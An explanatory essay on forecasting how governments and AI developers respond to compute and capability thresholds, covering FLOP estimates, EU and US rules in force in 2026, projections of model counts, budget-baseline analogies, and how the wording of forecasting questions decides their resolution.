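# Forecasting how governments and AI developers respond to capability thresholds and compute caps

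## Capability thresholds, compute thresholds and compute caps

Governments and AI developers have adopted rules and promises that require reporting, testing or restrictions once a model passes a certain amount of computation or level of ability. A forecaster can use trends in computing power or test scores to estimate when a model will reach such a threshold, but those trends don't show how anyone will respond. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which provides for a voluntary review of the most capable models up to 30 days before developers release them to outside partners. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) reports that in the next eight weeks an export-control order shut down Anthropic's frontier models for nineteen days, and that the government had published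 no criteria for its review. A forecaster who had predicted those models' abilities exactly and read the June order closely would still not have predicted the shutdown.

### The terms and their scale

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as additions and multiplications. In *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues compare this total to the distance a car has travelled. It differs from a chip's speed, which is measured in FLOP per second.

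Laws and policy proposals repeatedly use two training compute totals, 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. Pistillo and colleagues cite an estimate that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, was trained with 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. By that estimate, the lower figure is about half of GPT-4's total and the higher one is about five times it. A chip that ran continuously at 10^15 operations per second (an illustrative round number) would need about 317 years to reach 10^25 FLOP. Ten thousand such chips would need under twelve days to reach 10^25 and about four months to reach 10^26.

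There are two ways of arriving at the number, as Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, explain. One starts from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed of each × share of that speed in actual use × seconds of training

The other starts from the model. For the common design in which every parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) takes part in handling every token (a word or piece of a word), the usual approximation is

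training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For example, training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take an estimated 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the lower figure and below the higher one. Training compute is harder to estimate for more complicated designs, and Erben and colleagues call for standard methods.

Whether a model crosses a compute threshold also depends on which compute one counts. Pistillo and colleagues note that "training compute" usually covers only the final pre-training run, the long first phase in which the model learns from raw data. The European Union's AI Act uses a cumulative count that also includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. One model can therefore have two correct training-compute figures, one below a threshold and one above it.

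A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which duties such as reporting or testing apply. A compute cap is the maximum amount of compute that a training run, company or country may use. The two are easy to confuse because the same number can serve as either. Proposals have used 10^26 FLOP both as a trigger for reporting and as a cap, and one proposed moratorium would start at 10^24 FLOP, about a twentieth of the compute used to train GPT-4.

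A capability threshold is a level of measured or judged ability, for instance in cyberattack, at which safeguards or restrictions are meant to start. Definitions vary, and the difference can change the answer to a forecasting question. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, define the term by "model capabilities and adequate mitigations" together, but acknowledge that others mean capabilities alone. Under their definition, a model that can write a dangerous cyberweapon may not have crossed the threshold if its safeguards are good enough, whereas under the capabilities-only definition it has crossed, and the safeguards are the response. The capabilities-only definition suits forecasting better because it separates the event from the reaction to it.

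An if-then commitment is a promise to take a stated measure if a model reaches a stated capability. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a framework of such commitments.

### Why regulators chose compute, and what it misses

Compute is attractive as a threshold largely because developers can estimate it before training starts. They have to plan a large run and buy or rent the chips in advance, whereas nobody can test the abilities of a model that does not yet exist. Outsiders can also check the figure afterwards, at least in principle; Erben and colleagues discuss comparing the hardware-based estimate with the parameter-based one, protecting whistleblowers and monitoring large computing clusters. And because a run large enough to cross a high threshold costs millions of dollars, such a threshold spares universities and small firms without a list of exemptions.

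However, compute matters only as a rough proxy for capability, which is itself a rough proxy for risk.

Algorithms improve, so the same ability takes less compute each year. If the requirement halved annually (an illustrative rate), then after three years a run of 1.25 × 10^24 FLOP would match what once took 10^25, but it would fall below a threshold fixed at 10^25. The number of models above a fixed threshold also rises. Pistillo and colleagues count two models above 10^23 FLOP in 2017 and more than 200 when they wrote. A fixed threshold therefore comes to cover too many models while missing others it should cover, and they conclude that any compute threshold needs a mechanism for updating it.

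Work done after pre-training further weakens the link between training compute and capability. Fine-tuning and better prompting can improve a model as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some methods as much as a more than twentyfold increase, at a small fraction of the cost. The AI Act's cumulative count includes the operations used for fine-tuning but doesn't measure how much they improve the model. Developers can also shift compute from training to use, where training totals don't count it, by letting a finished model work longer on each question or by sampling many answers and keeping the best.

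A model's purpose also matters, because a specialised model of biological sequences may be dangerous at a size that would be harmless in a chatbot. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, since revoked, addressed this with a second threshold of 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological data, a thousandth of its general threshold. But it is hard to verify how much of a model's training data was biological, and a developer could avoid the lower threshold by adding enough text to the training data.

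Pistillo and colleagues conclude from this that a compute threshold should be used to select models for closer examination, not to determine how dangerous they are. That seems right, and most specialists appear to accept it. In the autumn of 2024, Schuett and colleagues asked 166 experts to rate 98 statements from −2 (strong disagreement) to +2 (strong agreement). Support for capability thresholds averaged 1.13. Support for defining some thresholds by training compute averaged only 0.28, and no other statement divided the respondents more. They widely agreed that compute alone should not determine whether a risk is unacceptable. The researchers warn that by asking about thresholds, they may have suggested that thresholds are desirable.

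In the survey, respondents outside the private sector favoured using compute to select models for further scrutiny (average score 0.79), while those inside it leaned slightly against (−0.17). All five averages printed for the private-sector group in this comparison are multiples of one-twelfth, so the group probably had only about a dozen people. The split is therefore only a hint about where opposition to such rules would come from and how long they might survive.

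Capability thresholds don't use compute as a proxy for capability, but they depend on tests that are still immature, and the party best placed to run those tests is often the company that wants to sell the model. The survey's respondents rated conflicts of interest among their strongest concerns (1.54). *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, by Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), calls thresholds "often imperfect but necessary" and recommends that governments be ready to replace the metric as well as the number. By the time a forecast trend reaches a threshold, the rule may therefore use a different metric.

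### Thresholds in force in December 2026

The European Union and the US federal government now set their thresholds in different units. Pistillo and colleagues quote the European provisions, which are articles 51 and 55 of the AI Act. The American provisions are in section 3 of the June order. The last row gives the general form of a developer's framework because levels and promises differ between companies.

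| Rule | What triggers it | What follows | Who decides, and who can move the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Cumulative training compute above 10^25 FLOP, which creates a presumption of "high impact capabilities" | The provider must evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and ensure cybersecurity | The presumption follows from the figure; the European Commission can raise or lower the figure by delegated act |
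| US order of 2 June 2026 | Cyber capability at or above a threshold on a classified benchmark, which makes a model a "covered frontier model" | The developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners, and may help to select those partners | The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials |
| Developers' own frameworks | A level of ability that the company has defined, for instance in cyberattack | The safeguards or restrictions that the company has promised for that level | The company, on both points |

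The law firm Pillsbury notes that California and New York have also passed laws on frontier models, and that a draft federal bill would temporarily override certain state AI laws. Bommasani and colleagues reported in June 2025 that Illinois legislators were considering a bill that would require developers to publish safety protocols and undergo yearly outside audits. A question about "the American threshold" therefore can't be answered unless it names a statute or an order.

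The European duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has had the power to fine providers since 2 August 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The EU postponed other parts of the Act in July 2026 but kept the original timetable for the duties on the largest models, according to Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force*.

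The American arrangement has no sanctions. The order expressly withholds authority for any mandatory licence or preclearance, and R&D World (2026) describes its 30-day review window as "down from 90". Semafor's *View* relays a Politico report, based on people familiar with the plans, that the vetting would cover only the top models of US developers. But the powers listed in a threshold rule are a poor guide to the powers a government will use, since the nineteen-day shutdown took place under this weaker regime through a legal instrument that the June order does not mention.

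### Crossing, declaring and responding

A question of the form "what happens when models reach this threshold?" contains three separate events, and each needs its own evidence.

Whether a model has crossed a compute threshold is a fact about the model that can be calculated once people agree on what to count, and trend extrapolation works well for forecasting it. Crossing a capability threshold is also a fact about the model, but nobody observes it directly, because a test score only estimates what the model can do.

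A declaration is a statement, by someone with the authority to make it, that a threshold has been crossed. It can come before the crossing. Erben and colleagues propose that providers notify the authorities when they commit resources to a training run, before the run begins, though they add that the EU still has to clarify what counts as reasonable certainty that a model will exceed the threshold. A declaration may also never be made, or never become public. The White House completed its framework in August 2026 and has kept it confidential. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that neither the administration nor the companies have to release results or say who took part. OpenAI's submission of its Astra model for review became known because its chief executive, Sam Altman, disclosed it. The NSA could designate a dozen models without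 outside forecasters ever being able to score their predictions about those designations.

More parties may soon be able to make such declarations. Six companies that signed a voluntary accord with the Trump administration agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 to monitor model safety, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues preferred accredited third parties (1.28) to state bodies (0.89) or the companies themselves (0.79) as judges of whether a model has exceeded a threshold.

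A response is whatever a government or developer then does, including nothing. Survey respondents agreed that companies should disclose a breach, but not on what else they should do. The second most divisive of the 98 statements was about whether capability thresholds should decide if development pauses.

Suppose, for illustration, that a model has a 90% chance of crossing a capability threshold within a year. If it does, there is a 60% chance that someone declares the crossing, and a declaration has a 50% chance of leading to a binding restriction. The chance of a restriction following a declaration is therefore 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 27%. Restrictions can also arrive without a declaration. A 10% chance of one after an undeclared crossing adds 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.1, or 3.6%, and a 2% chance if the model never crosses adds 0.1 × 0.02, or 0.2%. The total chance of a restriction is about 31%, whereas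 a forecaster who assumed that crossing the threshold always leads to a restriction would put it at 90% or more.

The 50% in this example is a conditional forecast, a probability given that some other stated event does or does not happen. A natural starting point for it is a base rate, the share of similar past cases in which the same thing occurred.

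## How a trend forecast assumes a political outcome

Many published forecasts of AI progress give no probability for how governments and developers will respond. They project compute or capability forward, compare the result with a rule as it reads today, and report what the rule will then cover. Such a forecast contains an unstated political assumption about whether anyone will reconsider the rule before the trend reaches it. Reconsidering a rule or commitment means deciding to amend, tighten, postpone, suspend, repeal or stop enforcing it. The assumption is easy to miss when the technical work around it is careful, as it is in two projections from the spring of 2025.

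### Counting the models above a line

In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) estimate how many models will exceed the main training compute thresholds by the end of 2028. They project how much compute developers will use for training each year, then divide each year's total among models of different sizes, following the pattern of earlier years. They also have to settle on a size for each year's largest training run, because it sets the upper limit for that year's models.

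To illustrate these steps, suppose developers use 4 × 10^27 FLOP for training in one year. A quarter goes to the largest run, which uses 10^27. Half goes to ten runs of 2 × 10^26 each, an eighth to twenty runs of 2.5 × 10^25 each, and the rest to models below 10^25. Eleven models then exceed 10^26 FLOP. If every run later becomes ten times as large while the shares stay the same, thirty-one models exceed 10^26, but the number within a factor of ten of the largest run is still eleven.

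Kumar and Manning's median forecast is 165 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, with a 90% interval of 103 to 306. For 10^26 FLOP, the median is 81 and the interval is 45 to 148. In their forecast, more models cross each of these fixed thresholds every year than the year before. If the threshold instead covered models trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run to date, the median would stay at 14 to 16 new models a year, or about 60 over four years.

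The AI Act places its heaviest duties on models above 10^25 FLOP. The median forecast of 165 such models is therefore a forecast of the European Commission's workload, but only if the Commission keeps that threshold. If the Commission raised it to 10^26, the median would fall to 81, which is below the bottom of the 90% interval for the original threshold. That interval reflects uncertainty about compute and how developers divide it, but not the Commission's power to change the threshold. Kumar and Manning do acknowledge that thresholds can move in either direction and that firms may avoid releasing models that would fall in scope.

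Kumar and Manning took the 10^26 figure from the AI Diffusion Framework, a US export-control rule that used it to identify "controlled models". In May 2025, less than three weeks after the date on their paper, the US government said it was withdrawing the rule. The abstract of the version they presented at a workshop of the 2025 ICML machine-learning conference still names the framework. The withdrawal did not make their estimate of 81 models less accurate, but that number was no longer an estimate of how many models the rule would control.

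A month after Kumar and Manning, the research organisation Epoch AI published a similar projection, *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). It covers only "notable" models, such as those that are highly cited, widely used or the best of their time. In its median scenario, the compute used in the largest training run grows 4.6-fold a year and the yearly number of notable models grows by 18%. The number of notable models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP then rises from about 30 at the start of 2027 to 235 by 2030. A conservative scenario, in which investment levels off, gives 61 by 2030, and an aggressive one gives 528.

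Epoch AI says that regulators who use a compute threshold must either deal with a large number of models or raise the threshold over time. It also says that its projection leaves out the effect of regulation on the number of models. These points are more useful to a regulator than a count alone, but Epoch AI doesn't say how likely regulators are to choose either option.

The researchers checked their scenarios against physical limits. Early versions implied more electricity demand in 2030 than seemed reasonable, so they cut the assumed investment in the largest training cluster by about a third in the median scenario, to $200 billion, and by half in the aggressive one, to $1 trillion. They describe no comparable check on politics, yet the aggressive scenario makes a political assumption when it explains such fast construction partly by AI developers bypassing red tape.

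### Seven assumptions about people

A count of models above a threshold can depend on at least seven assumptions about what governments and firms will do. The last example in the table is hypothetical.

| Assumption | Example from AI policy |
|---|---|
| Nobody changes the number | The Commission can raise or lower the AI Act's 10^25 FLOP by delegated act |
| The rule starts on time | The EU postponed other parts of the AI Act in July 2026 |
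| The authorities enforce it | The Commission could not fine providers of the largest models until a year after their duties began, and it need not use the power now |
| Regulators accept the measure | The US order of June 2026 uses a classified cyber benchmark, so a FLOP count cannot show which models it covers |
| Firms do not rearrange their work around it | A developer could stop a run at 9 × 10^24 FLOP, or keep a larger model off the European market |
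| The governing coalition stays | President Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 executive order, including its compute thresholds, on returning to office |
| No incident intervenes | A serious cyberattack with a model trained on 5 × 10^24 FLOP could lead the Commission to lower its line |

The assumption about measurement matters even for models that already exist. By the middle of 2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly disclosed models above 10^25 FLOP and another 22 that it could not confidently rule out. When a developer had disclosed too little, Epoch AI often inferred training compute from benchmark scores. On models with known compute, these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Epoch AI also chose not to count fine-tuned versions as separate models, and noted that discussions about the AI Act at the time suggested the same approach, provided that fine-tuning did not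 significantly change a model's risk. A regulator who interpreted the law as counting those versions separately would get a longer list.

Each of the seven assumptions is plausible, which is partly why forecasts don't mention them, but it is less likely that all seven hold. If each had a 90% chance of holding until the end of the forecast (an illustrative figure) and they were independent, the chance that all seven held would be 0.9^7, or 48%. At 95% each, it would be 70%. In practice they are not independent, because a new government is more likely both to change the number and to stop enforcing the rule. The assumptions therefore tend to fail together, which makes the chance that all seven hold somewhat higher than this calculation gives, but still well below the 100% that a forecast implies by not mentioning them.

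Regulators who reconsider a rule can also tighten it, and the trends behind these forecasts give them reasons to move in both directions. If the largest run grows 4.6-fold a year, as in Epoch AI's median scenario, a regulator who wants to keep a threshold of 10^25 FLOP in proportion to the largest run has to raise it about 450-fold over four years, to 4.5 × 10^27 FLOP. But the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 1.8 to 5.3 a year, according to estimates that Epoch AI cites. A regulator who wants the threshold to mark the same ability therefore has to lower it by a factor of about 10 to 800 over the same period, to between about 10^24 and 10^22 FLOP.

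An understaffed office has a reason to raise its compute threshold, while an office worried about capable models trained with little compute has a reason to lower it. A forecaster who sees the number of models above the threshold growing and assumes the threshold will rise has replaced one unexamined political assumption with another.

### Current law and current policy

Government budget offices have dealt with a similar difficulty for decades, since they must project taxes and spending under laws that politicians may change. The US Congressional Budget Office explains that its projections assume current tax and spending laws generally remain in place. Brookings' *What are budget baselines* contrasts this "current law" baseline, in which temporary provisions expire on schedule, with a "current policy" baseline, in which Congress extends them.

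Much of the tax-cutting law that Congress passed in 2017 was due to expire at the end of 2025. Extending it would add $4 trillion to deficits from 2025 to 2034 when measured against current law, which assumes the tax cuts expire, but would add nothing when measured against current policy, which assumes they continue.

Congress took up the extension in 2025, and CBO published estimates using both baselines. CBO's *Estimated Budgetary Effects of Title VII, Finance* (2025) estimates that the tax section of the bill would increase deficits by nearly $3.5 trillion on one baseline and reduce them by $0.3 trillion on the other. For the law as finally passed, the Washington Examiner's *CBO says ‘big, beautiful bill’ will add $3.4 trillion to deficits* reports an increase of $3.4 trillion under current law and a reduction of $366 billion under current policy. These two estimates for the same law differ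 by almost $3.8 trillion because they rest on different assumptions about what would have happened to the old tax cuts without it.

CBO assumes current law because statutes require it to, even when lawmakers are unlikely to stick with that law, according to *Baseline 101*, a guide from the budget watchdog CRFB. The convention lets CBO measure what a new bill adds and keeps the office out of arguments about future policy. Politicians also have an interest in which baseline is used. In 2025 the chair of the Senate Budget Committee adopted the current policy baseline for the tax cuts instead, which allowed the Senate to make them permanent without finding money to offset them.

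Official forecasts of British fuel duty have repeatedly assumed rises that did not happen. Parliament requires the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), the UK's official forecaster, to use the government's stated policy and forbids it to consider alternatives, but also requires it to note risks. OBR's *Fuel duty rates and policy risks to our forecast* lists fuel duty as a risk because governments had changed the policy at most Budgets and Autumn Statements since 2010. The stated policy was to raise the duty with inflation every year. In January 2023 a parliamentary committee pointed out, in a release carried by Wired-Gov, that no chancellor had raised it since 2011. The Institute for Fiscal Studies wrote of the March 2023 forecast that the policy "stretches credulity to breaking point". In August 2026 OBR's *Fuel duties* still projected revenue from announced rises, with inflation-linked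 increases every year from April 2027.

Chancellors' past decisions were a better guide to future British fuel duty than the government's stated policy. Including the stated policy in the forecast was still useful because it showed how much revenue the government gave up with each freeze.

Kumar and Manning's forecast of 165 models corresponds to a current law baseline, because the threshold stays at 10^25 FLOP while training compute keeps growing. Their count of 14 to 16 models a year could serve as a current policy baseline, if one thinks the Commission's real policy is to supervise the few models nearest the frontier. The comparison is loose, because the tax cuts had an expiry date and everyone could see what extending them would mean, whereas the threshold has no expiry date. Regulators have also had little time to show which aim they would sacrifice to keep another, so two forecasters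 could reasonably disagree about what "current policy" is.

### Rules that change behaviour

The two baselines deal with uncertainty about the rule, but a rule can also change the behaviour that a forecaster is extrapolating. The general form of this problem is called the Lucas critique, after the economist Robert Lucas, who argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) that a statistical relation estimated under one policy may fail under another because people adapt to the new policy.

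The standard example is the relation between inflation and unemployment. Suppose, with illustrative numbers, that

unemployment = 5% − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation)

People expect inflation to stay at 2%, and unemployment is 5%. If inflation unexpectedly rises to 5%, unemployment falls to 3.5%. An economist with data on several such surprises might conclude that three extra points of inflation always reduce unemployment by one and a half points, and a government might then keep inflation at 5% permanently. People would come to expect 5% inflation, the gap between actual and expected inflation would close, and unemployment would return to 5%. The policy would fail because the data, though accurate, came from a period when nobody expected it.

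The same could happen with model counts. Epoch AI bases its estimate of how compute is divided among models on data from 2010 to 2024. The EU's duties on the largest models didn't begin to apply until August 2025, so developers in those years had little legal reason to keep a training run just below 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI reports that its method did fairly well at projecting past periods of up to five years, and Kumar and Manning also tested theirs on earlier years. These tests support the technical trend, but they can't show how developers behave near a threshold that triggers legal duties, because it triggered almost none in the test years.

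How much this matters depends on how close a model is to the threshold. A company that wants to train a model with 10^27 FLOP won't cut the run a hundredfold to avoid European paperwork, but one planning 1.1 × 10^25 might well trim it by a tenth. More companies will be in that position as a fixed threshold falls behind the frontier. Epoch AI expects 10^26 FLOP to go from the largest scale in 2025 to an average one for notable models in 2030. The Lucas critique is therefore a reason to trust the later years of these projections less than the earlier ones, but estimating how many models would disappear from the count requires observing firms under the new rules.

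### The case for extrapolating anyway

Although the political assumptions are doubtful, the forecasting group AI Futures Project argues against dropping the trend and relying on judgement. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes the group's model of when AI systems will automate coding and then AI research. The group's "best guess" is that quantitative trend extrapolation has a better historical record than intuition alone. A model also makes the reasoning explicit, so critics can change one number and see how the forecast changes.

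Their evidence on the historical record is informal. They point to early forecasters who compared computing power with the human brain. In about 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg each predicted that AI able to do almost everything would arrive in the late 2020s. The authors think such predictions have held up well beside what most contemporaries would probably have said, though that comparison is partly guesswork. But Hans Moravec, whom they also credit, predicted in 1988 that such AI would arrive in 2010, and later moved the date to 2040.

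The forecasters' rule of thumb is that a trend will continue for about as long as it already has. They also use intuition. When their earlier model gave December 2028 as the median date for a "superhuman coder", Eli Lifland, one of the group, chose 2030 himself because he expected the model to contain errors he had not found. He now thinks that his explicitly corrected date looks more accurate than the one from the trend alone.

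A stronger reason to keep politics out of the forecast date is that political guesses add noise, and people who study chips and benchmarks have no special skill at making them. If they included these guesses, two forecasters with identical technical views could publish different dates, and readers could not tell whether they disagreed about engineering or about governments.

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project acknowledged that it had not made clear whether its dates were predictions of what would happen or assumed that neither government intervention nor anything else would slow development. Its supplementary material implied that the forecasters had adjusted for such slowdowns, but some of them had assumed there would be none. The group now treats all its forecasts as conditional on progress going as fast as is technically feasible, which it considers more informative than trying to estimate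 the likelihood of various slowdowns.

One of the group's forecasters gives a 60% chance that by January 2030 there will be an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. That figure assumes no slowdown, so a reader who takes it as a plain prediction is in effect setting the chance of a slowdown at zero. Someone who wants to know what will happen still has to estimate that chance. Suppose, for illustration, that a serious slowdown has a 20% chance of happening, and that if one happened, the milestone would have a 30% chance of arriving in time. The overall probability is then 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.3, or 54%.

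Leaving slowdowns out of a forecast amounts to guessing that their probability is zero, so the objection about noise is weaker than it first appears. If the true chance of a slowdown is 20% and the other two figures are right, any guess between zero and 40% gives a more accurate overall probability, because it is closer to 20% than zero is. When a slowdown is very unlikely, or the forecast covers only a few months, including a guess can improve the forecast less, and a poor guess can easily make it worse.

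A forecaster can keep political uncertainty out of the technical estimate by publishing the political probability separately, or by stating the political condition and letting others estimate its probability. With the condition stated, Kumar and Manning's headline forecast would be 165 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028 if the Commission keeps the threshold at that level and firms do not change their plans to avoid it.

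## Writing questions that catch the response that occurs

Estimating the chance that the European Commission keeps its threshold requires defining what would count as keeping it. Many errors about political responses start with how the response is defined. A forecaster estimates the chance of one kind of action, usually a new law, and the government then acts in another way. A low estimate scores well, but it misleads readers who took it as the chance that the government would act at all.

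### The range of responses

Governments can respond to a threshold in at least seven ways, listed here from the weakest to the strongest in legal force.

| Response | Example |
|---|---|
| Public statement | President Trump's encouragement of "self-policing" by AI companies |
| Voluntary framework | The June 2026 order on review before release |
| Private request | The government's dealings with OpenAI before the release of GPT-5.6 Sol |
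| Binding directive under existing powers | The Commerce Department's directive to Anthropic of 12 June 2026 |
| Regulation | The AI Diffusion Framework of January 2025 |
| Statute | California's frontier AI act of September 2025 |
| Treaty | A hypothetical agreement between states to cap training compute |

A response's legal force is a poor guide to its immediate effect. The September accord has a signed text, but AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes it as voluntary. A private request may delay a product without leaving any document. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told Fortune (2026) that the company had to work "very closely with the government" before it released GPT-5.6 Sol.

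An executive order can belong in several rows, because a president can use one to invite action, command it or do neither. The order of 29 September 2026 directs federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" and puts no obligations on private parties, according to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). If a question had asked only whether the president would sign another executive order on AI, this change in terminology would have been enough to resolve it yes.

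A government in a hurry tends to use powers it already has. A statute must pass both houses of Congress, and a federal regulation usually needs a published draft and a comment period, but an agency can issue a directive without any of these steps. Binding action can therefore be likely even when a statute is unlikely. Deadlock in Congress may make a directive more likely.

### Three questions and what they counted

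Metaculus, a site that combines the probabilities its users submit, opened the question *Will the US place restrictions on the total compute capacity* in May 2023. It was about whether the United States would, before 2026, limit the computing power that individuals or companies may have. Forecasters put the chance at 0.1% in December 2024, and the question resolved no.

They were right about that wording. But in January 2025 the US government issued the AI Diffusion Framework, which exempted 18 close allies from most of its limits and set quotas for a large middle group of countries (RAND Forecasting Initiative, *Will the United States government implement new or expanded export controls*, 2025). The rule did not count because it limited what a country may import, and the question covered only limits on what a company may own. Anyone who had read the 0.1% as the chance of any US government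 restriction on compute was wrong within weeks.

The wording of Manifold's *Will the US place restrictions on the total compute capacity* was also too broad in one respect. The background text says limits might come from concerns about cryptography, cryptocurrency or the environment, so an energy-saving law unrelated to AI capabilities could have resolved the question to yes.

The longer-term version, Metaculus' *Will the United States place restrictions on compute capacity before 2050?* (2022), stood at 39.9% in June 2026. That figure can be consistent with the 0.1%, because a constant chance of about 2% a year adds up to 40% by 2050, and forecasters who expect the pressure for limits to grow could reasonably give much less than 2% for 2025. The 40% also covers a limit that Congress adopts in 2031 and repeals in 2033, so it is not the probability that a cap will be in force in 2050.

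One question on the RAND Forecasting Initiative, a forecasting platform of the research organisation RAND, was *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation that substantively regulates*. It could resolve yes only if a bill that explicitly named AI and created binding requirements became law before 2026. Executive orders, agency regulations under existing law and non-binding guidelines did not count. The final crowd forecast was 1%, and no such law passed. In December 2026, Keith (2026) still wrote of "the absence of comprehensive federal legislation" in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*.

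Only one of the seven responses in the table, a statute, could have resolved RAND's question as yes. A treaty would not have counted because the criteria require a bill that passes both chambers, and only the Senate consents to treaties. The question was therefore a clear test of whether Congress would legislate, but it gave almost no information about the executive branch, which in 2025 abandoned the Diffusion Framework and set up a task force to challenge state AI laws.

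The criteria also left unclear whether the Take It Down Act qualified. The act, which bans publishing AI-generated intimate images of people without their consent, had already passed both chambers, and the criteria accepted "prohibited uses" of AI as a binding requirement. Only the background text made clear that the organisers did not think the act qualified.

The third question, which came closest to what happened, is from the 2026 edition of the yearly forecasting contest that the blog Astral Codex Ten (ACX) runs on Metaculus. Manifold's *[ACX 2026] Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute* reproduces the question, which is whether a law or executive order will introduce "at least one new AI safety requirement on any private entity" that develops or deploys AI models. Mandatory evaluations, incident reporting and access controls all qualify if they depend on a model's general capability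 rather than a particular application. The probability on Manifold, a play-money market, was 37% in January 2026, though hardly anyone had traded. By May, a more heavily traded copy of the question on Manifold stood at 26%, and one automated trader predicted that a vetting order the White House was considering would qualify.

The government acted twice in June, but on a plain reading of the question neither action counts. The executive order is voluntary, so it introduces no requirement. The directive to Anthropic was binding and controlled access, and "any private entity" can mean a single company. But the Commerce Department issued it under existing export-control powers, so it is neither a new law nor an executive order, and it named two models instead of setting a level of capability.

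The forecasts fit this reading. On 26 July, Metaculus' *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order* was still open at 21%, with 820 forecasters, and listed a "watered down" order among the reasons for a lower probability. September's order and accord added no requirement either. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) says the outgoing Congress may restrict exports of AI chips, but that would not be a safety requirement on a model. With less than four weeks left, the question is far more likely to resolve no than yes. That result would show no new federal AI safety requirement for 2026, even though the government took two of the most capable models off the market that year.

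### Adopted before a date, in force on a date

"Will the government adopt this rule at any time before date X?" and "Will this rule be in force on date X?" can have different answers, because a government can adopt a rule and drop it before then. The first question resolves yes permanently once the government adopts the rule, while the second stays open until date X.

Forecasting questions often use verbs such as "implement" and "enact", which leave unclear whether a rule counts if it is issued but never enforced. The Commerce Department issued the Diffusion Framework in January 2025 and announced that May, shortly before companies had to comply, that it would not enforce the rule. A commenter on Manifold's *Will the US implement software export controls for frontier AI models*, which stood at 77%, argued that the January rule had already settled the question as a yes. In January 2025, forecasters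 gave 75% to Metaculus' *Will the US enact export controls for some generative AI software* before 2026. By December, a Manifold question with the same title stood at 4%, so traders there apparently did not think an abandoned rule counted.

Manifold's *Will Trump broadly maintain the January 2025 AI diffusion export controls?* was directly about reversal and resolved no in August 2025. One commenter reasoned that failing to enforce the controls was enough to settle the question, whatever the plans for a replacement. But when RAND opened its export-control question that November, the department had not completed the formal rescission. The government had adopted the rule, had arguably left it on the books and was not enforcing it. A question writer has to say which of these facts decides whether a rule is "in force". One workable definition is that the rule legally binds someone on the date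 in question and the responsible authority has not announced that it will ignore violations.

Using the words "in force" does not ensure that a question measures whether a law lasts. Manifold's *When will a national law be in force in the US* resolves when a qualifying law first takes effect, and a later repeal does not reopen it, so it effectively measures adoption with a delay. Its rule for executive orders is stricter, because an order counts only if it survives the first 100 days after the other party takes the White House. President Biden's 2023 order would not have counted.

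The two kinds of question are connected by a simple formula:

P(in force on X) = P(adopted before X) × P(in force on X, if adopted)

Calculating the chance that an adopted rule survives reconsideration requires both the probability that it is adopted and the probability that it is in force on a given date. Suppose a forecaster gives a 25% chance that a rule will be in force on that date. That could mean a 25% chance of adoption with no chance of repeal, or a 50% chance of adoption followed by a 50% chance of survival. A 50% adoption forecast alone doesn't show how likely the rule is to survive either.

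Questions about a short-lived measure need to cover more than one date. The nineteen-day shutdown of Anthropic's models began on 12 June, so a question on whether the models were still shut down on 30 June would have resolved yes, and the same question for 31 July would have resolved no.

### Secret, delegated and single-firm responses

If the National Security Agency designates a model under the June order and nobody discloses it, a question about designations will probably resolve no. The forecast should therefore be the chance of a designation multiplied by the chance that it would be disclosed. For example, if those chances are 80% and 25%, the forecast should be 20%. A question writer can instead ask about something visible, such as whether a developer will postpone a release and cite a government review.

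Delegation makes questions harder to resolve because a government can tell an agency to regulate before any binding rule exists. The title of RAND's question on Congress includes laws that "authorize" regulation, but its criteria count only binding requirements. If Congress had merely told an agency to choose a compute threshold later, people could have argued for either answer. Manifold's *Will the US enact AI regulation for all Mythos+ models in 2026?* (2026) avoids this ambiguity by not counting an order to write rules until agencies publish a final rule. But the outcome then depends largely on the deadline. One automated trader put the chance at 15–18%, against a market price of about 35%, partly because a final rule by December would have needed a draft already open for comment in June. It is better to ask separate questions about the instruction and the final rule, with a later deadline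 for the rule.

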